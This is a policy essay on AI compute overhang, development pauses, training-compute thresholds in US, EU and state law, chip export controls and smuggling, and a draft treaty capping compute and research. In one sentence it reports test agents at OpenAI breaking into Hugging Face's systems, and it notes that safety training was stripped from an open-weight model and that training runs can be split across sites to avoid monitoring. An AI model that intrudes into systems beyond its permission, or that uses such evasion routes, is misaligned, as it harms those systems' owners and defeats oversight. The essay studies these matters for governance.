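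The difference matters because safety researchers may learn most from models that are almost dangerous. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away at today's pace and a three-year pause starts now.

| Progress after the pause | Years until the dangerous level | Years spent on the second half of the climb |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 2 |
| At the old speed | 7 | 2 |
| Twice the old speed | 5 | 1 |
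| Four times the old speed | 4 | ½ |

If AI progress resumes at its old speed after a three-year pause, the pause delays dangerous models by three years without shortening the period when nearly dangerous models are available to study. If progress resumes at four times the old speed, it catches up completely by the fourth year, so the pause gains no time and shortens that period by a year and a half. At an intermediate speed, the pause gains a year overall but shortens that period by a year. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people can learn about safety from weaker models. The pause also clearly helps if danger is closer than people think. If danger were one year away, three years without progress would postpone it by at least two.

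*Cruxes for overhang* gives several reasons to doubt that AI development would fully catch up after a pause. Companies learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better a year after a run of 10²⁷. Good models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data, and a pause interrupts all of these. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause makes things worse only if companies use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. Epoch's guess that a company needs about a year to increase its computing power tenfold also casts doubt on a quick catch-up, unless companies build new data centres during the pause without knowing when they can use them for training.

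AI Impacts also searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for cases where an outside event interrupted a trend and progress then jumped to catch up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers went on improving engines for military aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend line. Optical cables and particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, but their pauses came from technical obstacles rather than a ban.

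The group suggested several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. After biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, strict guidelines replaced the halt. Investors and students also lose interest in a field that governments have restricted. And progress on a component slows when the industry that is its main customer stops buying it.

Clean tests of this kind are rare, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. In the one good example, the air force was another large customer for the crucial component during the pause. AI chips would also have another large source of demand, from people using existing models. The history of AI may contain a second example. AlexNet's method was mostly old, and while it was neglected, demand from video games paid for better chips. After AlexNet, the compute used in the largest projects grew much faster than the chips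 improved. This was a hardware overhang, although it was created by neglect rather than a law, and the field took most of a decade to use it up.

### The piling up of ideas

A cap on training runs would leave people free to look for better algorithms. Some commenters expect this to create most of the overhang, since hobbyists and small companies would go on making existing models faster. New companies could also learn the leaders' methods during the pause, so more companies would be ready to compete when it ended.

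According to Forethought's reading of Gundlach and colleagues, the ideas of 2017 to 2025 produced a 21,400-fold gain at the compute developers actually reached, but would have produced only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a developer knew all these ideas but was capped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, suddenly lifting the cap would therefore increase its gain from them about 140-fold, in addition to giving it more compute.

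But the developer would probably not have known all of them. Finding the Chinchilla correction took over 400 training runs, nearly all of them far above such a cap, and several other methods look useless or harmful in small models. A cap therefore makes good ideas harder to find as well as less valuable. A cap set near today's largest runs would hinder discovery much less, because researchers could still run experiments larger than any from a few years ago. If the cap then disappeared overnight, companies might test many half-understood methods at once on very large models.

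Better algorithms also increase the number of copies that existing chips can run. If a new method halves the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twelve million copies instead of six million. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could do all AI research themselves, progress in software alone might keep accelerating with a fixed stock of hardware. In that case, stopping growth in the number of chips would not prevent a sudden jump. For this reason, proposals differ on what to restrict, and one draft treaty would limit research as well as training runs. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred to delay chip factories, because a five-year delay in opening a factory is harder to make up for than a delayed training run.

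### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares reject Altman's reasoning in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apes, but the change was far too quick for other animals to adapt to. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chips that could soon support a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. Keeping all the hardware in use would then give no protection.

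They support this by comparing a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. Yudkowsky had rejected attempts by Cotra and others to predict AI's arrival date from this kind of comparison with the brain. Here the argument only needs the comparison to show that AI could become far more efficient, which is a weaker claim. But the objection depends on how quickly an AI would find the more efficient design, and the comparison doesn't show that.

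They also argue that racing ahead does not teach anyone how to build an AI that cares about the right things, because companies train these systems without knowing how to shape their goals. The case for steady progress assumes the opposite, that researchers learn important things about safety from each stronger model. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the last column of the table above matters little and the total number of years matters a great deal.

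Critics call Altman's argument an excuse because in January 2025 he announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. More chips mean a larger overhang if a better algorithm turns up, so the plan fits badly with his essay. But his motives don't affect whether the argument is correct, and people with nothing to sell had been making it since 2010.

### The shortage and the pauses of 2026

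Events in 2026 test parts of the argument. Newman describes the years before ChatGPT as an overhang, when factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and most office work already happened on computers. By May 2026 he was writing about a shortage of computing power. His example of spare capacity is Colossus, the cluster on which xAI had trained Grok 3. xAI could not make use of it and handed it over to Anthropic.

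If other companies want idle chips this badly, they would quickly take up the chips that a pause released. A company that wanted to train a giant model afterwards would have to take chips away from paying customers. But companies can redirect chips from customers to training much faster than they can build new ones, so chips in use still count as an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* had treated an earlier shortage as evidence that no spike would follow a pause. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that factories were already working as fast as they physically could and would use a pause to catch up with demand. The shortage of 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody stopped buying chips.

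Several companies paused some of their work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it had halted reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Governments caused other delays. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

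These pauses were too short to show whether chips pile up. If the stock of chips grows 2.3-fold a year, it grows by about 3% in two weeks, and a 3% larger training run would not produce a measurable jump. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science and programming, less than a week after restarting its largest run. That was too soon for the run to have contributed, so the gains are not evidence of catching up. The export-control delays are even less relevant, because they stopped companies from selling models, but companies could still train them and learn from them.

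The pauses do offer some evidence about how restrictions end. AI Impacts asked whether a cap would disappear suddenly or gradually, and the August restrictions ended within weeks, once the companies that had imposed them were satisfied. In late September OpenAI stopped all training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and did not say when it would restart. If that pause lasts many months, it will be a better test of whether one company can catch up, though OpenAI's rivals have continued their work and it would get ideas from them in the meantime.

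### Slowing down without stopping

Most recent proposals would slow AI progress rather than halt it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress deliberately, but they did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they wanted governments involved because no lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

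In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although "progress will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are a rich source of knowledge about what can go wrong.

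This reverses a common use of the overhang argument. People who wanted to continue development said that researchers need strong models to study. Amodei agrees. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* explains that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too limited for anyone to study deception or loss of control seriously. He now thinks the models are good enough to learn from and that researchers need more time. In the table's terms, he wants the second half of the climb to take longer.

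A speed limit still lets some chips pile up, but fewer than a halt does. If the stock of chips grows 2.3-fold a year and the largest permitted run grows 1.5-fold, the gap after two years is

(2.3 / 1.5)² ≈ 2.4

which is about one ordinary year's growth in chips. A two-year halt would leave a gap of more than 5. The greater difficulty is getting everyone to accept the limit. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If only some countries slow down, the others gain ground on them. That is a loss of lead and a separate problem from an overhang, although fear of it could make a government drop its limit suddenly and so produce one.

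Bostrom had proposed a different schedule earlier in the year, in a paper on the timing of superintelligence. He mainly considered the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of ordinary causes unless AI leads to better medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He listed an overhang of chips or algorithms among the ways a badly designed pause could do harm. Supporters of a longer pause answer that a proper one would also stop chips and algorithms from improving, and would end only when there was broad agreement that it was safe to proceed.

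Under Bostrom's plan, the pause would come as late in the rise of AI capabilities as possible, so researchers could spend it studying the system that worries them. But the training run would be over by then, so the pause would begin when the most chips were free to run copies. With the figures used earlier, those chips could run between a few thousand and several million copies. A company that started all of them on the day the pause ended would cause a sudden jump even if nobody had made a new chip in the meantime. To avoid this, the number of copies would have to rise in steps, much as AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling on training runs gradually instead of letting it expire.

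## Training-compute thresholds and chip export controls

A government that wants to cap the size of training runs and raise the cap in steps has to know how large each run is. Early writers on AI risk had little reason to think a government ever could. If an ordinary desktop computer was enough for a human-level mind, as Yudkowsky suspected, officials would learn nothing by counting computers. They could instead try to stop the idea behind such a mind from spreading, but governments have a poor record of suppressing ideas. In the 1970s, American officials tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.

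Large training runs need equipment that few people own. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. They estimate that in 2022 fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's new chips was a high-end AI chip for data centres. A regulator could monitor those chips and ignore laptops, phones and games consoles.

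### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

A big cluster is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data centre needs permits and can cost billions of dollars. A chip's owner can cut off other users, and while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Chips are also easy to measure, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

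Few companies can make advanced AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing other firms' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect the supply of AI chips almost everywhere.

The argument is stronger for chips than for their use. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but most large data centres hold ordinary computers, and the photograph doesn't show what they are running. Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regulator has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every training run.

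Sastry and colleagues also worry about governments having too much control over compute. Officials could use the ability to switch off chips against their opponents, and hackers could gain that ability too. The researchers recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated and reviewing every threshold at least once a year.

### Legal thresholds

The United States had the first major rule of this kind. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any run up to then, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models that learn from biological sequences the line was 10²³, because such models might help someone design a weapon. Companies also had to report any cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. At 30% of its peak speed, a cluster of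 that size would reach the main line in

10²⁶ / (0.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 39 days. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities. The Commission can also change the threshold, though the Act has no formula for doing so.

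California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with that threshold in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but requires less of developers than the vetoed bill. Since January 2026, every developer above the threshold has had to publish information about its new models, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from initial training to later stages.

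New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and adopted its revenue test. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

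The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used a training-compute threshold, placing the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP under export control. The Trump administration never enforced the rule but kept the legal power behind it. In 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive the Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The letter named the models, so the requirement did not depend on their training compute.

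| Measure | Line in FLOP | Other test | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Size of cluster | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate other models | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | Closed weights only | Formally rescinded this month |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
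| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A revenue test exempts a university or start-up that trains one large model, and officials can check revenue more easily than FLOP. But it also exempts a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells very little, however capable its models are.

### How many developers cross the lines

In February 2025 no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that by April two models had passed that threshold and about 30 had passed 10²⁵. It projects a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148, and a median of 165 above 10²⁵, with a range of 103 to 306.

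These are counts of models, and the leading companies each release several. The two models of April 2025 came from at most two developers. If each developer has five models above a given threshold in 2028 (a guess), 81 models above 10²⁶ would come from about 16 developers, and 165 above 10²⁵ would come from 33. That is far more developers than today, but still few enough for a regulator to know each one.

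The numbers stay small because crossing the thresholds is expensive. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the same assumptions (an H100 at 30% of 990 trillion FLOP per second, for $5.60 an hour), 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost about $520 million. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, it would cost about $190 million. The cost will keep falling as chips improve.

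### Getting under a threshold

Training to a given level of ability also takes less compute as methods improve. At the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI reported, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later, and California's threshold would not apply to the new model. Sastry and colleagues reply that the strongest models will still come from the few companies with the most compute, as long as larger runs keep producing better models, and that a threshold will still cover those models.

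That works well where the danger comes from a model being ahead of all others, but poorly where it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because that help is just as useful after better models exist. To keep catching models with that ability, officials would have to lower the threshold every year. Instead they face pressure to raise it, since more models cross it every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations.

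A developer can also use distillation to get some of a large model's ability with little compute. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way. Its larger V3 model was also below the EU's threshold, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators can still regulate the company that trained the large model, and that company can limit who uses it. These controls work less well when the large model's weights are public. For example, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models with $200 and a single graphics chip.

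Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to detect. The cluster rule in Biden's order applied to single data centres, so a company with five smaller ones might not have had to report any, although the 10²⁶-operation threshold for models would still have applied. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training on large numbers of scattered gaming chips technically infeasible. Splitting a run between a few large data centres has since become more practical, but the company still has to obtain the chips.

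### Compute at the point of use

Thresholds are based on the compute used in training, but reasoning models also gain ability from compute used later, when the model answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could "derail" the use of training thresholds. Eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he softened the claim, saying that it complicates the thresholds.

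He gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but performs like a 10²⁷ model when it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer. This fits an estimate he cites from Epoch AI, that ten times more inference is worth between 3 and 10 times more training. Since 10,000 is four steps of ten, the gain lies between

3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000

and the small model would perform like one of between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the lowest figure is above the EU's line, though slightly below California's.

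Such a boost is expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent (a made-up price), an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. No company could offer answers at that price to millions of users, but somebody who needed only a few answers about a weapon could afford them. The gains also tend to level off after compute has been multiplied by ten a few times, although companies keep finding ways to raise that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

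Ord would keep the thresholds. Models above them also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute. He suggests that regulators judge a model by how it performs with a generous inference budget, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. A second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, could apply to models that have learned to reason at length, though this would make the rules less clear. The EU could also classify models by their tested abilities, which SB 53 does not allow.

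Companies can also use inference compute during training, by having a strong model work on hard problems at length and training its successor on the results. This compute counts towards the threshold. But Ord reads the EU's rules as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could use a far stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. He thinks this strengthens the case for regulating companies rather than models, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

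Heavy inference also helps regulators by limiting how many copies of a model can run. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the chips that could have run six million copies of a new model can run only 60,000. A thief who copies the weights also gains less, because he still has to pay for the inference.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do and a less reliable guide to the harm it might cause. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at the task after training on less than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover every dangerous specialized model would also cover many harmless ones.

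Supporters mostly accept this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and values them as a way to pick out models for closer study. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes compute as an initial metric, to be followed by safety tests. A company knows its compute budget before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Catching a harmless model is also a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one, because the first gives a developer some extra paperwork while the second may leave a dangerous model with no scrutiny at all. So a threshold makes sense as a filter if regulators have other tools for small specialised models.

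### American chip controls

Export controls go further than thresholds and try to deny access to compute. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which BIS also restricted in October 2023. DeepSeek later used H800s to train V3.

The 2023 rule also restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether renting out computing time counted. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

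In December 2025 Trump relaxed the controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. A rule issued in January limited shipments to China to half the quantity that went to American customers. It also required the chips to be tested in the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff as they passed through. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, according to *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), an account of a US House committee report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Tencent's allocation was 150,000. At the rate used earlier for the H100, 150,000 chips could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, well above California's threshold.

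Many of the H200 chips got no further than Hong Kong because Beijing restricts their import. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. In November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping this generation of chips to China that month without explaining why, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

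On 19 November a new BIS rule closed much of the rental route. The seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres taken together. The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the limit comes to

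12,000,000 / (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At 30% of their peak, 760 chips would need about five months to do the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3, and nearly a year and a half to reach 10²⁵. A run the size of V3's is therefore practical under the rule, but a leading run is not.

The rule may not last in this form. BIS says that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, which surprised the industry. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to restrict such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

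### Smuggling and the Blackwell fingerprints

Export controls cover the sale of a chip, and BIS has no routine way to learn where the chip ends up. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that must regularly prove their location, describes two American prosecutions. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged $300 million of servers that took a similar route. Investigators built both cases from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. By one estimate, $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

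Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, provides the strongest technical evidence that Chinese developers use restricted chips. Before training starts, a program fills the network with random numbers. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores it has. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it is not allowed to sell to China, have 148 or 152 cores. That is more than the older Hopper chips have, including the H100, H200 and H800. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the starting values. Unemployment Labs looked for the kind of chip that would reproduce those values.

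Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while their earlier models matched its Hopper chips. The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). The researchers estimated that two of the Chinese models each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months.

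The method identifies only the chips that created the starting values. A company could have trained the model on different chips, though it would have had little reason to. A match also doesn't show where the chips were. A company that rented them in Malaysia before November may have broken no rule, so the finding is stronger evidence of a gap in the controls than of smuggling.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

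Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the new rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Executives have an interest in complaining, but their companies also rented American chips abroad, which suggests that they could not get equally good ones at home. The seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models is also consistent with the controls having hurt.

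The opposite reading is based on how small that gap is. DeepSeek matched o1 within months of its release. By 2026, after four years of controls, four Chinese companies had strong open-weight models on sale or free to download. On this view, the restrictions mainly pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less compute and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sastry and colleagues had warned of both effects, although they thought every developer already had very strong reasons to save compute.

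The gap alone can't show whether the controls matter, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. It would probably have been smaller, since the rest of the record suggests that more compute helps. The 2026 models are weak evidence that the controls don't matter. If their developers used Blackwell chips, the controls leaked, and the models' quality doesn't show what Chinese companies can do without such chips. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for the sceptics, because it was trained on an older chip, the H800. But the H800 had much the same processing speed as the H100, though its links were slower, and distillation from American models may also have helped.

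The controls also changed almost every year, and Chinese companies usually had some legal way to get good chips, so strict controls have never been tested for long. They probably made compute scarcer for Chinese developers and kept their largest runs smaller, without holding them more than about a year behind. The controls may backfire later, because Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it would accept worse chips for now to build an industry that needs no American technology. If it succeeds, the United States will lose much of its power over the supply of AI chips, and any later agreement to limit them would depend on China monitoring its own factories.

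## A draft treaty that limits both computing power and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out, in fifteen articles, a possible agreement between governments to limit AI. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it. All four work on MIRI's governance team, which also produced the highest estimates of algorithmic progress.

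MIRI once hoped to write a seed AI and later kept its research secret. Its staff now think that if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, the result will probably be human extinction. The treaty would stop everyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which its authors think could take decades.

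### The cap and the inspections

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Those with public weights can't be withdrawn, so people could keep using them, but the agreement would ban training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

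Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train as they liked. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to show their code and data to a new international technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will get more out of a 10²⁴ FLOP run by the time a treaty takes effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below the fleets countries already had, and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

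Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a monitored facility. The owners could keep the chips. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers perform about

16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore train small models but would need impractically long to break the cap.

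At the larger sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs. They could also require slow links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. The technical body would track new chips from the factory on. The two leading governments could limit how many chips factories make each year, which would leave a smaller overhang of computing power if the agreement collapsed.

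### Why the authors think a cap alone would fail

As algorithms improve, the same 10²⁴ FLOP will produce better models. To match what 10²⁶ FLOP buys today, developers need a hundredfold gain. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

log 100 / log *g*

At a threefold gain this comes to 2 / 0.477, or a little over four years. The other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different answers:

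| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20× | 1.5 |
| Ho and others | about 3× | 4.2 |
| Forethought, fixed compute | 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | 7.2 |
| Byrnes | 1.3× | 17.6 |

MIRI's rates come from years when later developers could learn from ever stronger models. No stronger models would appear under the treaty, so a 60-fold rate would probably not last.

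Scher and colleagues base their argument on the threefold rate, at which the largest cluster a government could safely leave unmonitored would shrink by two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the power of most home computers, so inspectors would need to monitor home computers after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

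They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Citing the 2024 paper by Ho and others, they say the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. The technical body would have time to lower the cap if progress were steady, but a jump might come with little warning. Finally, someone might develop a kind of AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, and a cap on FLOP would do little to stop it.

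The treaty would therefore restrict research on training methods that greatly increase general ability or greatly reduce the compute needed. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run over many sites to escape monitoring. The technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Signatories could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make the cap last.

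### Forethought's reply

Forethought argues that the threefold rate is a poor guide to progress under a cap, because much of the past gain depended on larger training runs. If future methods also depend on larger runs, a hard cap would stay effective for longer than Scher and colleagues expect, and banning research would be less necessary.

The earlier illustration of scale-dependent methods, with a gain that grows as C^0.3, shows why. Suppose such a method saves a factor of 3 at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is

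3 × (10⁻²)^0.3 ≈ 0.75

so under the cap the new method would be slightly worse than the old one. A developer who discovered it would have no reason to use it.

The 13-month doubling time in Forethought's reply is for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The treaty's cap is a million times higher, so past ideas would have helped more at the cap than that figure suggests. It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way.

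The reply also answers the worry about steady progress better than the worry about jumps. Google trained the original transformer with less than 1/40,000 of the compute that the proposed cap allows, so the cap would not have prevented its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the transformer gave a 725-fold gain at a later scale, far more than the 7.2-fold gain that the treaty proposal cites. Another idea that good would close the hundredfold gap at once. The experiments therefore weaken the case for a research ban in ordinary years but give more reason to worry about a rare breakthrough.

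Even without a research ban, governments could learn how fast algorithms were improving, because the treaty lets the technical body test models trained below the cap on computing power. If the results were alarming, the body's director could immediately lower the cap for thirty days. Governments could begin with the cap alone and restrict research only if the tests showed rapid progress, but they would risk an algorithmic advance too large to correct for in time.

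### The opposite approach in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed almost the reverse. It is a year-by-year story of what its authors recommend rather than what they predict. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

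Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on what AI systems may do. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use many copies of those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

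Forethought reports that the largest training runs in this plan grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, or about 4.6-fold a year. The governments also try to slow algorithmic progress. The plan is attractive because a hidden project could use a good algorithm but not the chips in inspected data centres.

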